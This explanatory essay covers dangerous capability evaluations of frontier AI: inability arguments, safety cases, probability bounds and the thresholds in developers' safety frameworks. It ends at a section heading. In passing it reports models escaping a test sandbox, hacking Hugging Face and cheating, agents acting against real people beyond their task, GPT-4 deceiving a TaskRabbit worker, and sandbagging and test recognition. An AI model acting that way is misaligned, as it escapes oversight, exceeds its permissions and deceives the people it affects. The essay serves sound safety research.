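# Dangerous capability evaluations: the case for measuring what an AI model can do before asking what it intends

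## What a dangerous capability evaluation is

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has abilities that could contribute to severe harm. Evaluators worry mostly about biological weapons, chemical weapons and serious cyberattacks. Developers of the strongest models run these tests before a release, and government institutes and outside groups run some of their own. Developers then use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections.

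The tests concentrate on frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The term has no agreed exact definition. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as one that is close to or above the average ability of the most capable existing models and also differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. California's 2025 law instead covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

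The meaning of "severe" varies just as much. Shevlane and colleagues had in mind tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The California statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, sets the bar for "catastrophic risk" at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars in damage. The statute's casualty threshold is a few hundred times lower, so a model could meet it while falling far short of the one in the 2023 paper.

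### Capability and propensity

Researchers distinguish an AI model's capability, which is what it can do when someone tries hard to get it to do it, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do when left to act. A locksmith, for example, is able to open your front door but tends to leave it alone. The everyday word for propensity is "intentions", but that word suggests an inner life, which researchers don't need to assume to run a test.

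Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers assess a model's capability to cause extreme harm and, separately, its propensity to do so. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) use "propensities" to mean the objectives and drives that a model might develop during training, and add that researchers understand very little about them.

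Because the definition of capability assumes that the model "tries hard", refusals can distort the results of a test. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons, and this tendency to refuse is a propensity. A model that declines every question in a virology exam scores zero, whatever it knows. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos 5.1, refusals lowered the results on several biology tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), some of the published scores therefore come from an earlier "helpful-only" version, from which the company had removed the training to refuse. Even that version declined or did badly on a small fraction of the tasks, but Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

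Safeguards, such as filters and access rules that limit harmful use, similarly complicate these evaluations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The underlying capabilities are the same, but the results of a test on Fable alone would depend on the strength of its safeguards as well as on what the model can do.

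### Misuse and misalignment

A capable model can lead to a catastrophe in two ways. One is misuse, where a person causes harm with the model's help. The other is misalignment, where the model pursues ends or uses means that its developers did not want, which can happen without any malicious person being involved. OpenAI treats both as real possibilities. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model, "whether that’s due to misuse or misalignment".

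When someone misuses a model, that person supplies the intention and needs only the model's obedience, so doing what the user asks becomes part of the problem. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, notes that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, as when it obediently helps a malicious user. It adds that a model that breaks a rule in an attempt to be helpful can be misaligned but not dangerous.

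Sometimes one model has both properties. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. According to CSIS, humans may have supplied the underlying objective, but the models did much of the rest by themselves. The break-in required both real hacking ability and a tendency to go well outside the assignment.

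Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, covering both misuse by people and harm from misaligned models. Skill in cyber-offence and in acquiring weapons would be useful to a terrorist. Situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, would mainly be useful to a misaligned model that evades human oversight. The other six are deception, persuasion, political strategy, long-horizon planning, AI development and self-proliferation (getting out of its environment, earning money and running further AI systems). Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several of these capabilities, and noted that a model need not have all of them itself, since users, hired people or other AI systems can supply some. They did not cover harm that depends mostly on how AI interacts with society at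 large, or harm from models that do important jobs badly.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. The reverse of this rule is the inability argument, that a model is safe enough because it cannot do what the harm requires.

### How it differs from a benchmark and from an alignment evaluation

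An ordinary benchmark is a standard set of tasks, in coding or mathematics for instance, that people use to compare models. For a dangerous capability evaluation, evaluators start from a harm and work back to the tasks. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart explain that evaluators first assess how a system could cause harm, then design proxy tasks, which are harmless or partial tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones.

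The score then needs an interpretation that a benchmark score does not. CSIS pictures someone on a ladder below a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible, and the rungs are the expertise, money, materials and access that the person already has. AI can add rungs, but how much that matters depends on which ones were missing. A model may explain uranium enrichment very well to a user who has no centrifuges, or write propaganda for a user who has no audience. An impressive result therefore does not show by itself that a model is dangerous, and CSIS wants evaluators to also specify the harm, the actor, the bottleneck that the model weakens and the obstacles that remain.

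Benchmarks can still help developers judge risk. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three ways developers use tests for this purpose. The least demanding is to compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer can infer that it adds little danger. A more demanding method is to ask experts which missing skills hold attackers back, then test whether the model supplies them. The most direct is to simulate a large part of the threat from end to end and see how far people get with and without the model.

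In practice, a test counts as a dangerous capability test more because of its purpose than its subject. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 puts virology tests in its chapter on catastrophic risk, but it puts protein design and organic chemistry in a chapter on general capabilities, next to legal work and spreadsheets. This doesn't mean the abilities themselves divide so cleanly.

An alignment evaluation tests a model's propensities. Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluators to check, among other things, whether a model pursues long-term goals that neither its developer nor its user supplied, seeks power, resists shutdown or colludes with other AI systems. They also included resistance to malicious users in alignment evaluation, which fits with treating refusal as a propensity.

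The two kinds of test also yield different kinds of evidence. If a model completes a hacking task once, it can do at least that much, so Barnett and Thiergart call the result a lower bound on ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because a better attempt by the testers might have succeeded. Good behaviour doesn't establish a model's propensity with comparable certainty. Shevlane and colleagues observed that a model's claim not to object to being shut down reveals little about what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent it. They expected comprehensive alignment evaluations to be the hardest part of the programme to build.

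Some tests fall between capability and alignment evaluations. For example, Anthropic measures whether its models can complete covert side tasks without detection. This is an ability, but the company reports it in the alignment chapter because it mainly bears on whether anyone would notice a misaligned model at work.

### From the first tests to routine publication

When Shevlane and colleagues wrote their paper, developers already tested models for bias, truthfulness and toxic language, but very few tests, all of them recent, addressed catastrophic harm. ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became the independent organization METR, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. During the GPT-4 tests, the team used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd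 jobs. OpenAI and its outside testers had also examined GPT-4's skill in cybersecurity operations and its ability to purchase certain chemicals.

Months later, in November 2023, the British government launched its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models before and after deployment. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. Such a framework describes in advance the levels of ability, called capability thresholds, at which the developer says stronger protections are needed. By April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed six companies with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

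Developers began to publish the results routinely too, in a system card, also called a model card or model report, which documents the safety testing of a new model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that publication backs safety claims with evidence and lets outsiders scrutinize the methods. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released system cards two days apart. Anthropic's is more than 200 pages long. OpenAI amended its card on three later dates that month, partly to correct misconfigured health evaluations.

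By November, Mowshowitz had read so many of these documents that *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), his blog review of the latest Anthropic card, covered only what was new. He thinks the companies' decisions are mostly good, but he complains that the last step, deciding from the data whether a model has crossed a threshold, remains "a function of vibes", and he asks what higher number would have changed the answer.

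The testing itself carries risks, as Shevlane and colleagues had warned it might. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond their assigned task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that allowed most of the work to resume around the start of October, including tighter control of internet access and live monitoring.

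### The kinds of test and who runs them

Knowledge questions are exam questions on subjects such as virology, sometimes with images. In agent tasks, evaluators give the model tools and a goal, then measure how much of a long job it completes. In expert red-teaming, specialists ask the model for dangerous help and rate what they get. In a controlled trial, one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it with only the tools they would otherwise have. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift.

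The Frontier Model Forum notes that automated tests are relatively quick but often give an incomplete picture, while studies with people take longer but come closer to the real situation. Anthropic sometimes skips uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, reasoning that the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

Developers do most of the testing. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house. Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for internal evaluation, because a developer's own researchers know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders do. The weakness is that the company testing the model also sells it. Shevlane and colleagues suggested an internal testing team that reports directly to the company's leaders and is separate from the people who build the models, with outside researchers and auditors as a further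 check.

Some of that outside capacity now exists. METR tested Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, helped develop several of the biology tests that Anthropic uses. Britain's AISI has built tests for its main concerns, which include cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, and autonomous agents. State evaluators can also draw on national security expertise that companies lack, as AISI stresses.

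In 2026, the United States set up a voluntary government process for testing AI models' cyber capabilities. President Trump signed an executive order in June, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, that the White House had completed the testing framework by its deadline. The benchmarks are classified, and the government asks participating developers for access to qualifying models for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards and decides which models meet them, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models and the agencies make the final decision.

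## The argument for measuring capability before intentions

A developer who releases a model because it did badly on tests of virology or hacking is relying on the inability argument, even if no document spells it out. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes it as the implicit argument behind any use of capability tests to show that a system is safe. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

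1. A catastrophe requires certain abilities.
2. Evaluators can list those abilities.
3. Evaluators can measure them more reliably than they can measure intentions.
4. Evaluators can measure them before they become dangerous.
5. Therefore, while a model lacks the abilities, nobody's intentions, its own or its user's, can yet produce a catastrophe through it.

The argument needs Premise 1 because, if a catastrophe could happen without the abilities, their absence would not show that the model is safe. The other three premises concern the evaluators. If those premises fail, the model might well be safe, but its developer would have no way of knowing. The conclusion leaves open whether the model is friendly or hostile, and it no longer holds once the model has the abilities.

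### The probability bound

Premise 1 has a simple mathematical form. Let H be a catastrophe that happens through a particular model, and let C stand for the model having the capability that H requires. Every possible future that contains H then also contains C, while some futures contain C without H. So H cannot be more likely than C:

P(H) ≤ P(C)

Splitting the risk into two factors shows why intentions drop out:

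P(H) = P(C) × P(H | C)

The second factor, P(H | C), is the probability of the catastrophe given that the model has the capability. It depends on everything else, including whether the model is hostile, whether a terrorist gets hold of it, how well the safeguards work, and luck. Since this factor is at most 1, the product never exceeds P(C).

Suppose, for illustration, that evaluators test a model and put P(C) at 0.01. The risk is then at most 1%, even if the model is certain to attempt the catastrophe and nobody tries to stop it. If P(C) is instead 0.9, the cap is 90%, which rules out almost nothing. To bring the cap back down to 1%, the developer would have to show that P(H | C) is at most about 0.011. That requires evidence about intentions or safeguards, which a developer relying on the inability argument does not need.

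P(C) is how likely evaluators think it is, after testing, that a model has the ability. It is not a frequency, because a model either has the ability or lacks it. Failed tasks lower P(C) only as far as they are convincing evidence that the model lacks the ability. If the tests are bad, P(C) and the cap it sets stay high even when the model scores low.

The bound also depends on finding every route to the harm. If either of two capabilities, C1 or C2, would be enough to make the same catastrophe possible, the bound is P(C1 or C2). Suppose evaluators test only for C1, estimate its probability at 0.01 and report a maximum risk of 1%. If P(C2) is 0.30 (again an invented number), the true bound is between 30% and 31%, depending on how much the two overlap. The reported figure is too low by a factor of about thirty because the list in premise 2 omitted C2.

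If H has a single route that requires both abilities A and B, its probability is capped at P(A and B), which cannot exceed the smaller of the two probabilities. The developer therefore only has to show that the model lacks one of the abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument of this kind that Google DeepMind published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a misaligned model needs both great stealth and an awareness of its own situation to do severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them.

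### Three hard cases

In practice, a lot turns on what counts as the model's capability. Three awkward cases help to pin that down.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. If the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, the diamond is safe without a guard, whatever the infant's character. Under the inability argument, a hostile but incompetent model is safe for the same reason, which seems right for as long as the model stays incompetent.

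A model that can't carry out an attack may still be hostile. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which tests the criminal potential of language models in a simulated environment, compared two Anthropic models. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided failure on 85.2% of turns and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 84.2%, but the "over-harm rate" was 18.3% for Haiku and 5.0% for Sonnet. Measuring execution alone would have missed that difference. The paper warns that choosing a model as safer because it scores lower on dangerous tasks does not change its propensity, which later training or better supporting software could then make dangerous, so an incompetent hostile model needs a new test after every upgrade.

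A well-meaning model poses the opposite problem if someone steals its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and train it further. A thief can train away the model's refusals, so its good intentions protect nobody. The inability argument is most useful here, because a thief gains little by stealing an incapable model. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask developers to show that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if they had published it with all restrictions removed.

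But the thief can also add abilities. Clymer and colleagues therefore require a further claim, that the system will stay incapable while it learns or while people modify it. A developer who controls the weights can watch for improvements and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous, but can't withdraw a stolen copy. Barnett and Thiergart add that tests for misuse only work if evaluators are better than attackers at finding what a model can do, and that after a leak attackers can do this about as well as evaluators. They cite experts who believe that determined states could steal frontier weights. C must therefore cover what a skilled thief could turn the model into, not just what it could do when tested.

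Persuasion is a harder case for the argument. A model might be unable to carry out an attack itself but able to talk capable people into doing it. Premise 1 still holds, because the catastrophe still requires the abilities, but they now belong to someone else, and a test of the model's technical skill will miss them. The obvious fix is to count persuasion as another route, C2, that evaluators have to test for separately.

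*VirtualCrime* gives some reason to test models for persuasion. The most sophisticated behaviour in its simulations was concentrated in deception and coordination, while the figure for technical behaviour stayed at or below 3.3% for every model that played the attacker. The paper concludes that safety work aimed at technical help in biology or cybersecurity does not address these social behaviours. However, the result is weak evidence of how large the danger is, because a simulated crime is very different from persuading a real virologist to take part in mass murder, and real accomplices can refuse or call the police.

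### Safety cases and the place of inability

Engineers already have a format for arguments of this kind, called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an organised set of reasons, backed by evidence, for believing that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the format in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). It spread to other industries after a series of accidents, when critics doubted that following fixed design rules made companies think hard enough about whether the whole system was safe. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise.

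Buhl and colleagues sketch a possible safety case for a frontier model. It covers a model that anyone with a free online account can use, and it expires once improvements have used up a safety buffer, which includes a year's expected gains from better prompting and supporting software. The objective is to keep the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model crosses none of a list of capability red lines, and the evidence includes test results, expert consultation and reports from outside red-teamers. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

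Inability is one of four kinds of argument that a safety case can use. Clymer and colleagues explain all four with the robber and the diamond:

| Kind of argument | Why the diamond is safe | What the developer claims |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting |
| Control | The robber is in jail | The system could not cause one given the restrictions around it |
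| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | The system could cause one, but reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | The head of the security service vouches for it | A credible AI adviser judges the system safe |

Developers will probably move down this table as their systems become more powerful. Control arguments are much like inability arguments, since both are meant to show that the system cannot do the harm, but control arguments also take into account the monitoring and isolation around the system. Trustworthiness arguments are the first in the table to depend on the system's propensities.

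Clymer and colleagues rate dangerous capability evaluations as strong evidence, able to bring catastrophic risk below an acceptable level without other arguments, provided that the model falls short of danger by a wide margin. They rate the evaluations as weak in "scalability" because a system that could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too, so developers could no longer show that it lacked them. In March 2024, they wrote that AI systems seemed "utterly incapable" of catastrophic outcomes. Since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it has been hard to keep describing AI systems that way, at least where computers are concerned.

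### The cyber inability template, step by step

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed public version of the argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, a collaboration between Britain's institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. Its top-level claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They attach no number to "unacceptable" because they think linking test scores to a numerical risk limit would suggest a rigour the field lacks. The rest of the template breaks the claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough for a test to support.

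Developers start with risk models, each of which names an attacker, a means of harm and a target. In the worked example, the AI system helps a technically minded non-expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. "Helps" means that, with the system, the non-expert performs as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next skill level up. Developers need not test every combination of attacker, means and target. They should concentrate on the easiest ones, because a system that cannot manage those is unlikely to manage anything harder.

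That shortcut works only if what is easy for people is also easy for models. Barnett and Thiergart point out that AI systems may have abilities radically different from humans' because they learn so differently. If so, a model could fail an apprentice's exercise and still succeed at a task the apprentice couldn't do.

Next the developer chooses proxy tasks, since nobody can test an attack on a real power grid. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. Scoring is simple because the solver either finds the string or does not. One set covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them.

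A developer can use a proxy task to argue that a model cannot carry out a real attack only if failure on the proxy implies failure at the attack. The proxy must therefore be no harder than the attack. Otherwise, a model might fail the proxy and still be able to carry out the attack. Success on the proxy does not prove that the model could carry out the attack, but the developer can no longer use that proxy to argue that it could not.

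The developer also has to decide what score counts as failure. Goemans and colleagues propose setting this threshold by measuring how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same challenges with only internet search. They acknowledge that volunteers in an experiment may lack a real attacker's motivation and face different constraints. They also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure to release a model have a reason to choose tasks it does badly on, so they suggest that outsiders review the choice of tasks.

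Evaluators then choose the test setting. The model can attempt the challenges alone, attempt them with hints from an evaluator, or assist human participants through a chat window. One setting is rarely enough, because an attacker with some technical skill might achieve more by building the model into an automated agent than by asking it questions. A trial with only chat users could miss this more dangerous use.

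The developer hopes the model will score below the apprentice's line in every setting. An independent reviewer should check the evaluation for serious errors, and the developer must argue that the score reflects the model's full ability. That argument must rule out sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms.

A low score in every setting supports the claim that the system cannot do the proxy tasks, which supports the claim that it cannot raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level. Similar results for the other easy risk models support the top-level claim that the system adds no unacceptable risk of conventional cyberattacks.

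The remaining attacks are of a kind nobody has seen before. No one can list them in advance, so the template relies on the developer's vigilance rather than on the model's inability to carry them out. The developer promises to monitor for new attacks, revise the safety case if any appear, and take the system offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues warn that harm may occur before monitoring catches it, especially if the developer has published the weights, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, object on formal grounds that this branch of the template attaches evidence directly to a claim without an argument to connect them.

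All of these steps have to hold, so small doubts about each one add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) puts probabilities on a seven-component fragment of the template. Being 95% confident in the whole fragment required 99.3% confidence in each component, because the probabilities multiply (0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95). With 90% confidence in each component, confidence in the whole would be only 48%. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and all necessary, so a case with several separate arguments for the same claim could do better.

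Even so, the probability bound is weak by itself. If the developer still has 5% doubt and uses that as a rough value for P(C), the bound caps the risk at 5%. The limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch was one in ten million a year, and to get near it, the developer also needs reasons to think P(H | C) is tiny.

According to the AI Security Institute, confidence in an inability argument should fall as a model's scores approach the threshold, because errors in the tests and in the placing of the threshold begin to matter. For more capable systems, it expects developers to add other arguments, such as evidence that safeguards prevent misuse.

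Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that safety cases for AI tend to justify a release after the model already exists. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not simply because it stayed in the air during a test. Their kind of safety case would begin before training, with questions such as which data to leave out, and continue until the developer retires the model. The objection is fair, but it concerns what developers should do in addition to testing, which remains worthwhile.

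### Why capability comes first

The bound is one reason to test capability before intentions. If P(C) is very low after a capability test, the developer can release the model without determining what it or its users intend. Testing intentions first would not let the developer skip the capability test, because someone could steal and misuse even a model with an excellent character.

Another reason to start with capability is that tests of it are much further along than tests of propensity, though both are immature. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of evaluating both as nascent, but Barnett and Thiergart write that researchers lack even a theoretical approach to measuring propensities. The closest thing is a honeypot, a staged situation in which a model could apparently do harm without anyone noticing. A model that tries to do harm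 has revealed a problem, but one that declines may be well-behaved or may have recognised the test.

Models are recognizing evaluations more often. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the research organization FAR.AI's site, reports more signs of this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 than in earlier models. Asking a model about its behaviour does not help much either. *VirtualCrime* interrogated models after the simulated crimes, and the two Claude models often refused under the more forceful framings, although their over-harm rates differed widely.

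If a model fails a capability test, evaluators can train it on examples of people doing the task and see whether it learns to do it. Clymer and colleagues call this the current gold standard for showing that a model lacks an ability. Tests of intention have no equivalent, because training a model to behave well changes what the evaluators wanted to measure.

A single capability measurement also helps evaluators assess the risks of both misuse and misalignment, as the rule of thumb from Shevlane and colleagues implies. If a model can find weaknesses in software, a criminal or the model itself could use that ability, so evaluators do not have to guess which threat will materialise.

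However, a low score is less reassuring about misalignment than about misuse. Barnett and Thiergart explain that, for misuse, evaluators only need to find the abilities that human attackers could bring out. A misaligned model acting for itself might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out. The same test result can therefore justify a lower P(C) for misuse than for misalignment.

None of this is a reason to put off research on intentions. Developers will need those tests when capability scores stop coming back low.

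### Objections to the premises

The best reply to premise 1, that catastrophe requires certain abilities, is that access can take the place of skill. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues give two examples from ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated two billion dollars or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over 460 million dollars. In both cases, a change reached a privileged system and controls failed to stop it, and no rare ability was needed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a narrow capability can have large consequences when it works through a powerful interface.

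How much this weakens the premise depends on the size of the harm. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues define severe harm as losses above one billion dollars, at least a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's loss falls short of this threshold. Both cases are far below the hundreds of billions of dollars that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind. The objection is strong for a model that controls important infrastructure and weaker for a biological attack, where technical obstacles provide much of the protection.

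Premise 2, that evaluators can list the abilities, fails if there is a route to harm that nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained on genomic data might notice biological threats that people have missed. Combinations of abilities are also a problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that several moderate abilities can add up to effective action in the right workflow, so an evaluator who checks each ability separately could pass all of them and miss what they make possible together.

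Even if capability is easier to measure than intention (premise 3), it can still be too hard to measure. The *Singapore Consensus* says that current tests are in general "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues assessed Google DeepMind's tests and found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no outstanding stealth on the tasks the company designed, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. The safety of a deployment depends on the second claim.

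Premise 4 depends on weaker "precursor" abilities showing up in tests well before the dangerous ones, as developers hope they will. Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing smaller experimental models before a big training run and repeating the tests at intervals during it. Clymer and colleagues proposed using easier versions of each task to measure the remaining safety margin. Barnett and Thiergart reply that nothing guarantees precursors will appear first. A dangerous ability may follow its precursor before the next round of tests, or one improvement in training may produce both at once. If the danger is misuse, a developer who discovers it late can still decline to release the model. But a misaligned model might already have done harm by then, during training or internal use.

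## Where developers set the thresholds

To make an inability argument, a developer first has to say which ability the model must lack. Developers do this in advance by setting capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. A useful threshold specifies who gets the model's help, what the help lets them do, how much help counts, and what they could have done without it. A threshold that said only "the model can help with biological weapons" would be too broad to be useful, because a university library can help with them too.

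Whether a model crosses a threshold depends partly on which users the threshold covers. A model that teaches a biology graduate a great deal may teach a professional weapons scientist nothing, so it could cross a threshold for helping novices while staying far below one for helping experts.

### The current wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), but it still applied the framework's thresholds two weeks later, in September 2026.

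OpenAI sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and "Critical" if it opens a new route. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | To do what | How much help | Compared with |
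|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could be catastrophic | "Significantly help" | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Design and deploy a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 | Replaces one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
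| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Novices with basic relevant training | Create known threats | "Meaningful" assistance | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or nobody | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production cycle of a regulated or new one | Enables the expert, or works without human intervention | Not stated |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Not stated | Scale up cyber operations | Removes existing bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Existing bottlenecks |
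| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Anyone with a high-level goal, or nobody | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack | Works without human intervention | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | "Uplift" | No generative AI |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not stated | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" through high-impact attacks | "Sufficient uplift" | No generative AI |

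Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons closely resembles OpenAI's High level for biology, but OpenAI asks only whether a novice could create a threat, while Anthropic asks whether one could also deploy it. A model that helped with production but not release would cross OpenAI's threshold but, on a plain reading, not Anthropic's. For new weapons, OpenAI considers an expert who needs the model's help to create one, while Anthropic considers a rich, well-educated team that lacks one rare specialist.

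None of the three companies puts a number on how much help counts as "significant" or "meaningful", so two careful evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the help qualified. OpenAI reduces the room for disagreement a little by setting in advance the automated test scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, then weighs those scores with the other evidence.

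Google DeepMind's wording is the loosest because it also leaves "severe" undefined. In April 2026 the company added a lower CBRN threshold, called a Tracked Capability Level, for attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomes the earlier warning but objects that the framework never explains how significant harm differs from severe harm. Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" slightly before its critical levels to reduce the risk that a model crosses a critical level unnoticed between rounds of testing.

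The baselines are all fixed in the past, so small increases in capability add up across models. If a developer compared each model only with the previous one, every increase might look small and no model would ever cross the threshold. But an attacker in 2026 is not limited to the tools of 2021 and may already have another company's model, so a new model can cross the threshold while adding little marginal risk.

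The companies consider other developers' models when they choose safeguards, but don't change their thresholds in response. OpenAI may relax its protections if it confirms that a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, but it must say so publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do when it judges the remaining risk. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

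### Why biology comes first

OpenAI gives the clearest published account of how a company chooses which capabilities to track closely. The risk must meet five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the capability to harm, and evaluators must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

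Biology fits this list unusually well. OpenAI warns that a new biological agent that spreads easily and kills many of the people it infects could cause millions of deaths, and that society would have few defences against it. Chemical weapons have less potential for harm, so the company tests for biological capabilities first and uses the results as an indicator for both. Google DeepMind also says that defences against some CBRN threats are hard to build, but it expects automated defence and social adaptation to help against cyberattacks.

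Google DeepMind keeps nuclear weapons on the same list, but Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that the new version gives no reason for the change and suggest that the company may now consider these weapons unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a lower "research" category for two reasons. The first is that although basic information about weapon design is public, a builder also needs fissile material, specialized equipment and a large amount of classified expertise. A chatbot cannot supply the material, and by the probability bound, the scarcity of that material keeps the risk of nuclear terrorism low even if the model has the knowledge. The second reason is that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so OpenAI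 could not measure the capability properly.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. It argued that the problem needs solutions across society and does not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. Google DeepMind still has a critical level for harmful manipulation, though it labels that level exploratory. The case of a model that recruits skilled accomplices suggests that persuasion is a separate route to catastrophe. If it is, a framework that omits persuasion does not protect against that route.

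### The dispute over cyber

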